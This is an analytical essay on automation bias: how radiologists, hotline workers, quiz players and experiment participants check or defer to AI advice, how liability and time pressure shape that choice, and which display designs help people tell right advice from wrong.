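Radiologists in the breast department had earlier mammograms and medical records, and they examined images closely when forming their own judgments, so lack of evidence doesn't explain what happened there. But each assessed over 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per case. One extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. They also thought the AI mostly marked harmless spots, many of which they had already considered.

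The lung radiologists were busy too, but they thought the AI caught things they missed and considered the extra time well spent. In all three departments, even simple cases took longer with the AI. In an earlier paper from the same hospital, *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, Lebovitz (2019) described how the AI made routine diagnoses more ambiguous, so radiologists had to weigh the time needed to resolve the ambiguity against a possible gain in accuracy.

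Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things affect whether people question an AI: whether doing so reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much other evidence their equipment offers. These are plausible, but the departments they studied differed in all three at once, so the study can't show how much each one matters.

The study also does not show that the lung radiologists' questioning made them more accurate. The breast radiologists may often have been right to dismiss the AI, though perhaps not always. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of a spot the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. The woman might have avoided the visit if the first radiologist had given weight to the AI's result, but nobody can be sure the AI was right without knowing her later health.

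### Resisting faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

In some jobs, the evidence needed to question the AI is part of the ordinary work. At a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault sometimes fed the scoring tool incorrect data, such as zeros in place of a family's history, so the workers saw a wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

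The workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the scores on the screen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest this was good judgment. Among the families investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, but for 15% of the others.

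Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They resisted these mainly in the top range, where the tool could label a call a mandatory investigation and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Despite this extra step, they were somewhat more likely to reject the label when it was a mistake, but they still sent 57% of mistakenly labeled calls for investigation, compared with 66% of all labeled calls.

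These results don't show that workers noticed anything wrong with a score. They may have decided from the call and the family's records and given the score little weight. Their decisions did follow the scores more closely after the tool was introduced, so they didn't ignore them entirely. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still see the family's records and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Workers who started later might do worse. Nobody varied these conditions, so this remains a hypothesis. The fault was also relatively easy to work around, because the correct history was available in another system. If the tool had used the right data but weighed it badly, the records would have contained no such discrepancy.

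### What changes people's minds

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents rate mammograms first without AI and then with it, and asked them to give a reason for any change. The residents changed the category in 216 readings. In 37% of these, they said the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and in 32% they said they trusted the AI over their own judgment. In the remaining 31%, the reason was something else or unclear.

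A resident who reports an overlooked finding has presumably looked at it, while one who reports trust in the AI may or may not have checked. The residents had to choose from three options, so their answers can't show much more than that. In 79 of the 216 changed readings, the AI had found nothing suspicious, and residents usually responded by lowering their own level of suspicion. Such a result is harder to check than a mark because there is no particular spot to look at.

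Of the changed categories, 61% moved closer to the rating of two experts and 37% moved further away. Comparing these results across the residents' stated reasons would show whether those who looked again did better than those who trusted the AI. Some changes might have happened without the AI, since every resident was seeing the images for a second time and the study had no comparison group.

People may also stop searching because another source agrees with them. For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. In 1,440 recorded decisions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, and then gave its final answer. When a team was wrong and at least one AI was right, the team missed the correct answer only 3.9% of the time. But when one of the AIs had given the same wrong answer as the team,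 the team missed the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

Agreement between the AIs could also mislead teams that had started out right. Teams gave up correct answers for wrong ones 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Judging from recordings of the games, one of the researchers attributed 55% of decisions when teams revised their answers to agreement between the AIs, 35% to the players' own knowledge, 4% to the AIs' explanations and 2% to the AIs' stated confidence. Players had good reason to discount stated confidence, since choosing the more confident side in a disagreement worked little better than chance.

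Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, but agreement from another source is also evidence. Suppose the plant installs a second AI, which is right 90% of the time like the first, and it agrees with the operator that the sensor is at fault. If all three make errors independently, the two AIs cancel each other out, leaving only the operator's own judgment. The sensor theory is then right 80% of the time, so the operator should keep it unless a further check contradicts it. Yet a study limited to the 20% of cases where the theory is wrong would show the operator rejecting correct advice every time.

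The quiz figure has the same limitation, because it covers only cases in which the team and the agreeing AI were both wrong. Such cases were also uncommon, making up no more than about 6% of the total if both percentages count the same kind of missed opportunity. Showing that teams gave agreement too much weight would also require knowing how often they were right when only one of the two AIs agreed with them.

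Agreement is much weaker evidence when the second source got its view from the operator. A colleague who has just heard the sensor theory, or a chatbot given shift notes that mention it, may simply repeat it. The operator might then feel confident enough not to walk to the gauge, even though there is no new evidence for the theory.

### Changes over years of use

Operators may change how they handle disagreements with an AI after repeated encounters. The longest record of such changes comes from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, who followed one hospital system through five years of using AI to detect blood clots in the lung. Radiologists' rejections of the AI's clot findings fell from 30% to 12% by the second year. Either learning or growing deference could explain the drop. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add a third possibility, that the hospital gave radiologists reasons to agree, such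 as fear of liability for a missed clot.

A made-up example shows why the rejection rate can't settle this. Suppose that 850 of every 1,000 findings are right and 150 are wrong.

| | Right findings rejected | Wrong findings rejected | Wrong findings accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 190 | 110 | 40 | 230 |
| Later, if radiologists get better at telling right from wrong | 10 | 110 | 40 | 50 |
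| Later, if they just reject fewer findings of both kinds | 76 | 44 | 106 | 182 |

The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases. Total mistakes fall too, even if radiologists have become no better at telling right findings from wrong ones, because most findings are right. But in that case they accept 106 wrong findings instead of 40. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and could overlook the rise in accepted AI errors.

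Specialists who didn't know what the AI or the first radiologist had concluded could help tell the two apart by reviewing a sample of both accepted and rejected findings. If radiologists had become better at spotting errors, they would still be rejecting most of the wrong findings. If they were rejecting fewer of both the correct and incorrect findings, they might have stopped checking, although accepting more advice from a reliable AI can be sensible. Records of which images radiologists opened, and for how long, would help show whether they still checked. So would their response to a change in the AI's accuracy, for example after a software update. If the AI became less accurate, radiologists who still checked should start rejecting more of its findings, while those who had stopped would not.

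The analysis should also follow the same radiologists over time. The hospitals adopted the AI at different dates between 2019 and 2022, and the staff changed. Rejections could have fallen partly because radiologists who tended to agree with the AI came to read more of the scans.

The existing data contain a few conflicting hints. Radiologists continued to diagnose clots in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had cleared. This figure should have fallen if they had begun to defer to the AI on everything, though it had little room to fall. Among the radiologists who disagreed most, the rejection rate dropped from about 65% to 30% by the second year but was back at about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that these radiologists may have deferred too much for a while and then become more independent, but the group did not necessarily consist of the same people each year.

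Follow-up scans help little in judging whether the rejections were correct, as only 26 patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected finding. On those scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's preview image of a suspected clot. They divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this:

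| Average share of alerts viewed this way | Agreement with the AI's clot findings |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who made moderate use of the alerts agreed with the AI most. Those who used the alerts least may have relied on their own reading, while those who used them most may have examined the AI's evidence closely and found more reasons to reject it. If so, ignoring the AI and investigating its findings led to the same rate of agreement.

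But moving a cursor over a preview is a crude measure of investigation, because radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived and could examine the suspected clot without using the preview. The highest agreement isn't necessarily the best, either. If frequent users of the preview were checking more carefully, their rejections should be correct more often than those of radiologists who rarely used it. The specialist review described above could test this.

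In the quiz tournaments, when the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams went from choosing the right one 27% of the time to 75% over the rounds. Growing deference to AI could not alone explain this, because the teams still had to decide which AI to follow. Some of the improvement may have come from changes in the questions and the AIs between rounds. But the teams may also have learned from seeing how each AI performed from one question to the next, whereas a radiologist may never find out whether a rejected finding was a clot.

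## Why checking often does not pay for the operator

In the cooling-water example, a $500 water sample was worth about $2,600 to the plant, because it made a correct decision 26 percentage points more likely and a wrong one would cost $10,000. But the operator has to leave the control room to take the sample and explain to a supervisor why other work is late, while the $10,000 would come out of the company's budget. If a wrong decision would earn the operator a reprimand that they would pay $200 to avoid, the sample is worth only $52 to them. An operator who would pay more than $52 to avoid the trouble of sampling will skip it, even though taking the sample would have left the plant $2,100 better off.

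### Effort and reward in a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice. A person who receives AI advice can do the task alone, verify the advice or accept it. On their account, people weigh the effort each option takes against what they expect to gain, though not necessarily consciously.

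They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so neither they nor the AI was clearly more accurate. In some conditions the AI also showed its route, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

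| What the researchers varied | Effect on accepting wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with no route shown | People accepted more of them in 25×25 mazes than in 10×10 mazes |
| Route highlighted on the maze | No clear effect in the two smaller sizes, fewer accepted in 50×50 mazes |
| Route written out ("left, up, right...") | More accepted than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no route |
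| Highlighted route that turned blue after crossing a wall | None accepted, in a group of 15 people |
| Bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent | Fewer accepted |

In a 10×10 maze, finding the way out takes little more effort than following the highlighted route. In a 50×50 maze, finding the way out is slow, but scanning the route for a crossed wall is still fairly quick. The written directions had to be traced square by square, which removed that advantage. The explanations reduced over-reliance only where checking them was clearly easier than doing the task. In the fifth experiment, people also put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes.

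Most of these results could also be explained by a lack of ability rather than a choice to make less effort. Someone following written directions through a large maze may try hard but lose their place and miss the wall. The bonus is a better test of choice because each participant did half the mazes for the small bonus and half for the large one, and the mazes were equally hard. If people accepted fewer wrong answers for the large bonus, they were probably holding back some effort for the small one.

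A maze also allows an unusually good explanation, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right. An AI that reports a cracked tube can list its reasons, but an operator who agrees with all of them may still need to check the gauge to know whether the tube is cracked.

### Who checks when checking is optional

Most research records whether people followed wrong advice but not whether they tried to verify it, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Two experiments from 2026 did log people's checking.

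Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 online participants six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Only 13% used no source at all, since some who skipped the websites questioned the chatbot further or asked another AI.

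Nearly three-quarters of the participants either always or never checked a website. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked, but people who trusted chatbots more checked less. These results are still consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, because they may decide once how much effort a whole task deserves. Someone who does that will check wrong answers no more carefully than right ones.

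Participants also earned little for the effort. A correct answer paid 10 pence, about what they were paid for half a minute of their time. Opening more websites did not make them measurably more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could turn up the same mistake and, like checking the old gauge in the plant, take time without improving the decision.

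Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, found that people responded only modestly to an AI assistant's errors. They asked 917 online participants questions about news events. Participants could find the answers in videos, and most could also ask the assistant. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third. When videos lasted under a minute, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part of the video for 7.9% of questions with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the misleading one. For videos of one to five minutes, where checking took longer, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%.

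In the misleading round, people who had not watched the relevant part answered correctly only about 20% of the time. But their confidence barely fell, so they had little reason to check more carefully next time.

The participants in both studies were ordinary internet users answering questions that did not matter to them. Trained operators may behave differently. In the space-capsule simulation, for example, the trained students made most of the necessary checks.

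### Time pressure and competing work

Professionals usually have more at stake than online participants, but they may have less time, and problems elsewhere can go unnoticed while they check. Suppose it takes the plant operator ten minutes to walk to the mechanical gauge and back. On a quiet night, the walk carries almost no risk. During a start-up, there may be a 5% chance that another unit needs attention in those ten minutes, and missing the problem may cost $100,000. The walk then costs $5,000 on average, more than even a perfect check is worth when $10,000 is at stake. Skipping the check is right for the plant as well as for the operator, so adding a second person to the shift would help, but telling the operator to be more careful would not.

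Even a glance can take time that a busy operator doesn't have. In Skitka's flight simulation, students could check the aid by looking at the gauges, but they also had to track a moving target. An event came up about every 40 seconds, and a gauge that went into the red reset itself after ten seconds. Students followed most of the aid's wrong directives, but they can't have done so because they overrated the aid. Skitka reports that they put the accuracy of its directives at about 82%, when it was 94%.

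The aid did not free the students' attention for checking, either. Those who had it tracked the target no better than those without it and rated the work equally difficult. Every student had the same workload, so the experiment can't show how many errors came from being busy.

Time pressure makes operators less likely to check, but it doesn't always lead them to accept the AI's advice. The hurried breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed usually dismissed the AI's marks. A hurried operator probably goes with whichever they already trust more, their own judgment or the AI's.

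### Blame for disagreeing with the AI

An operator who makes a mistake may also face a lawsuit or lose their reputation, and how harshly others judge them can depend on what the AI advised. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and was being sued. In one case, the abnormality was bleeding in the brain:

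| What jurors heard about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be chance, as each group had at most about 260 people. The increase when the AI had found the bleed is much larger. It may be rational, because a radiologist who ignores a correct warning may have been more careless than one who never received a warning. But jurors see only the overrides that went wrong, because radiologists don't have to defend correct rejections of false warnings in court.

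The effect on the radiologist's decisions can be large. Let q again be the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement. Suppose the penalty for being wrong is B if the operator followed the AI and 3B if they overrode it. The average penalty is then (1 − q) × B for following the AI and q × 3B for overriding it, so following carries the smaller penalty whenever q is above 25%. An operator who knows that the AI is right in only 30% of such disagreements would still protect themselves by agreeing with it.

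Researcher Grayson Baird says that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he adds that the radiologist's caution then leads to anxiety and further tests for patients. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, which makes an override easy to find years later.

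The same research team found that blame also depends on whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 mock jurors considered the same brain-bleed case. In each version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly saw no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

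A documented extra reading could therefore benefit the radiologist even if it changes nothing for the patient. The experiment doesn't show whether jurors gave credit for judging independently or just for looking twice. It also didn't include a case in which a patient was harmed because the radiologist accepted a false warning and, for example, withheld a stroke drug the patient needed. Without such a case, the experiment can't show how the blame for following wrong advice compares with the blame for overriding right advice.

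### Agreement as protection

An experiment on cancer treatment does include harm from both kinds of decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an American study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a patient harmed after her doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

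The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For either dose, all three groups rated the doctor higher when the AI had agreed, and four of the six differences are statistically clear. Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for both doses. Blame can thus push a doctor towards the AI's answer whether it recommends the usual treatment or an unusual one. The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

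Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize a different comparison, in which doctors who accepted nonstandard advice and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings. That result is compatible with the table, because a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice goes against the AI's advice but follows standard practice, and the two effects on the rating roughly cancel out. The effects are also modest. Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, and a slightly lower rating does not necessarily mean a lost lawsuit.

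Patients may react to a disagreement before anyone knows who was right. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung scan. When a radiologist alone put the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and advised another scan in six months, 63% chose to wait. When the radiologist gave the same advice but an AI put the risk at 5% to 15% and advised immediate tests, 48% chose to wait. Participants who saw the disagreement also rated the radiologist lower, at 6.8 out of 10 instead of 7.5.

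It may be sensible for a patient with two conflicting opinions to want the earlier test. But a radiologist who expects a lower rating for recommending less testing than the AI has a reason to go along with its warning. Ratings did not fall when the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, so patients' reactions encourage radiologists to accept the AI's warnings, but not its all-clears.

People in some professions are blamed for agreeing with an AI without checking. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations an AI had made up. The courts treated this as a failure to verify and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. Looking up a citation is quick and settles whether the case exists, so a court can reasonably expect every lawyer to do it. A radiologist often has no equally decisive way to check a faint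 shadow on a scan.

### Accountability for accuracy or for speed

Holding operators accountable can make checking worthwhile for them, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students in a flight simulation which aspect of their work they would have to account for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for response speed did not reduce these errors. A hospital that judges radiologists mainly by how many scans they read per hour may therefore be giving them little reason to check.

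The effect of accountability can depend on how reliable the aid is. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but only when they were not held accountable.

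Professionals may respond less to being made accountable, perhaps because they already feel answerable for their work. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in a simulator, and the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But this comparison came after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so it doesn't show that an employer could produce the same care by announcing a new policy.

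### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

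Article 14 should give operators some of the means to check, such as clearer output and a way to override it. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time per case or limit on workload. It also doesn't protect an operator from blame for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong.

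In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on which clinical decision support software is excluded from regulation as a medical device. One condition for exclusion, set by a 2016 law, is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA therefore recommends that developers describe the data and reasoning behind the advice. It considers software for urgent decisions unlikely to meet the condition, because clinicians would not have time for this review.

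Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify for this exemption, so the guidance does little for radiologists. For other clinicians, it encourages developers to show the information needed for a check. But failing the condition only means that the FDA regulates the software as a device. The agency also does not decide how many patients a clinician has to see in an hour.

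## Displays that help the operator check the advice

When the plant operator suspects the sensor and the AI reports an exchanger leak, the screen can show more than the words "exchanger leak". Designers have tried four kinds of addition, and each lets the operator find out something different:

| Addition to the screen | Example in the plant | What the operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the advice | "A steady rise over ten minutes is typical of a cracked tube" | What case there is for a leak |
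| A signal of doubt | An amber light beside the advice | How likely the advice is to be wrong |
| Access to the evidence | The mechanical gauge's reading beside the sensor's | Whether the pressure has really risen |
| A comparison of the two views | The arguments for "sensor fault" and for "leak" side by side | Where the operator and the AI part ways |

A display can help the operator tell right advice from wrong only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. For the 90% accurate AI, the odds of being right in a disagreement were 2.25 to 1, a 69% chance. Suppose the AI gives convincing reasons for 95% of its right advice and 90% of its wrong advice. Convincing reasons multiply the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the chance that the AI is right to 70%. If the old mechanical gauge confirms the rise in pressure, that multiplies the odds by 5.7, which raises the chance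 to 93%.

An operator who finds the AI's reasons persuasive may follow it far more often than a one-point rise justifies. Average accuracy can rise even when this happens, so judging a display requires separate figures for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Reasons for the advice

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice from an AI, which classified 10 of them correctly. Different groups saw different information added to the AI's verdict. The table shows how much the advice changed each group's accuracy, in percentage points.

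| Shown with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the AI | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the plain verdict, the written explanation made the gain about 1.6 times as large and the loss about 1.4 times as large. This is roughly what would happen if people just followed the AI more often. They did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, the explanation would do worse than the plain verdict with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

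The explanations were a poor guide to the AI's errors because an image classifier made the diagnosis and a language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V went through the usual warning signs and wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A layperson looking at a slightly uneven mole could easily agree.

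Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, people followed it more often with a poor written explanation than with a poor heat map (by 12 percentage points) or a poor set of similar images (by 9 points). Fluent writing seems to have persuaded people even when the content was weak.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by about 2 percentage points at most, whichever explanation came with it. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department on the study's August 2026 publication in *Nature Medicine*, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they know, but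 that for less experienced people, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

That may be true, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Someone who is right one time in nine without advice can lose only about 11 percentage points, even by accepting all the wrong advice. The laypeople started at about 70%, so they had much more to lose.

A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Slightly more of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as getting no case right when the AI was wrong. But each person saw only two or three such cases, and a student could get them all wrong without being influenced by the AI, so the label mixes deference with lack of skill. Counting how often people gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI would separate the two.

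In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result for explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis.

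Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Their own figures give this little support:

| What radiologists saw | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges come from separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, and gave right ones somewhat more often. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%), so some radiologists had better advice. One analysis that adjusted for this difference still favored showing the reasoning, but another, restricted to cases where all three formats were equally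 right or equally wrong, found no clear benefit.

Radiologists may not have used the reasoning to check the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they gave it 91% of the time with correct reasoning and 94% of the time with faulty reasoning. If they had been checking, they should have given it less often when the reasoning was faulty. The two figures come from different cases, so they are only a hint. The reasoning still did better than the ranked list, which seems to have led many radiologists to accept a wrong first entry.

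Explanations may be more useful when an expert can compare them with the image. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, and the less experienced gained no more than the others. The gain is an average over right and wrong predictions, so it could again come from following the AI more. But a dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border knows how to check the image for one, just as people could check the highlighted route through a maze.

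### Signals of doubt

A display can signal that advice may be wrong without the operator having to find the flaw. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such signals with 72 physicians, who diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group of physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different developers had rated each recommendation, and the light reflected their average rating. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

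The published summary gives one score for all six cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected the wrong recommendations and kept the right ones, or became more suspicious of all of them. Because the advice was wrong in half the cases, general suspicion could also have raised the score if physicians gained more by avoiding errors than they lost by rejecting good advice. Separate results for right and wrong recommendations would help settle this, as would a third group whose lights changed color at random. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

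Even if the physicians did get better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, that wouldn't mean they investigated. They could have rejected any recommendation with a red light without going back to the case. That shortcut is sensible if the light is reliable, but the light may be less reliable for ChatGPT's own mistakes than for planted ones. ChatGPT's own mistakes often occur in cases that also mislead the other models, whereas planted errors are unrelated to what those models find difficult.

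The table shows how much this matters for an AI that is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a single, equally accurate checking model. The light turns red when the two differ. To account for the errors they share, the table uses 0.60, the correlation mentioned earlier between two AI models.

| | Wrong advice with a red light | Right advice with a red light | Wrong advice with a green light |
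|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.60 | 36 | 36 | 64 |

In both situations, half of the advice with a red light is wrong, so the operator has good reason to investigate it. The green light is much less informative when the models share errors. Only 1% of advice with a green light is wrong if the errors are unrelated, but 7% is wrong if they have a correlation of 0.60, compared with 10% of advice shown without a light. At that correlation, a physician who stopped checking advice with a green light would miss most of the AI's mistakes. Adding more models would help only with errors that they don't all share.

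#### Conflict inside the AI

Conflict between parts of a single AI system might also work as a warning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. A language model assessed each car three times, from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. All participants received the verdict based on both as advice, but only half also saw the two separate verdicts.

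The table shows how often people followed the advice. The d′ values, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, are calculated from all the cars because participants gave no answer before seeing the advice.

| Photo and specification verdicts | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% | 0.23 |
| Agreed and shown | 80.0% | 75.0% | 0.17 |
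| Conflicted, but hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% | 0.39 |
| Conflicted and shown | 69.4% | 53.3% | 0.42 |

People followed both right and wrong advice more often when they could see that the verdicts agreed, and they got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Seeing the verdicts conflict hardly changed what they did.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. People were therefore correct to ignore conflict between the verdicts, and their mistake was to treat agreement as confirmation. Because conflict didn't predict errors, the experiment doesn't show that people ignore warnings. Testing whether they can use a meaningful warning would take an experiment in which conflict does predict errors and participants learn that it does.

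Half the participants also saw written explanations, which raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected stayed about the same, at 37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without. Participants who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, less than the 75% they would have scored by following every recommendation.

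A visible conflict can also make people more cautious even when the advice is right. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI when a second AI disagreed with it, whether or not the first was right. They also cite a more promising case, in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people less likely to follow wrong answers specifically. This may be because an inconsistency gives the reader a particular claim to examine, while a disagreement between two AIs only shows that one of them must be wrong.

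#### Advice that the AI withholds

An AI can also signal doubt by giving no advice. Suppose the plant's AI is right in 900 of 1,000 alarms and can identify 100 alarms where it is right only half the time. If it withholds advice on those, it is right in 850 of the other 900, or 94%. Operators should then follow its advice more readily, and look at the evidence themselves when it gives none.

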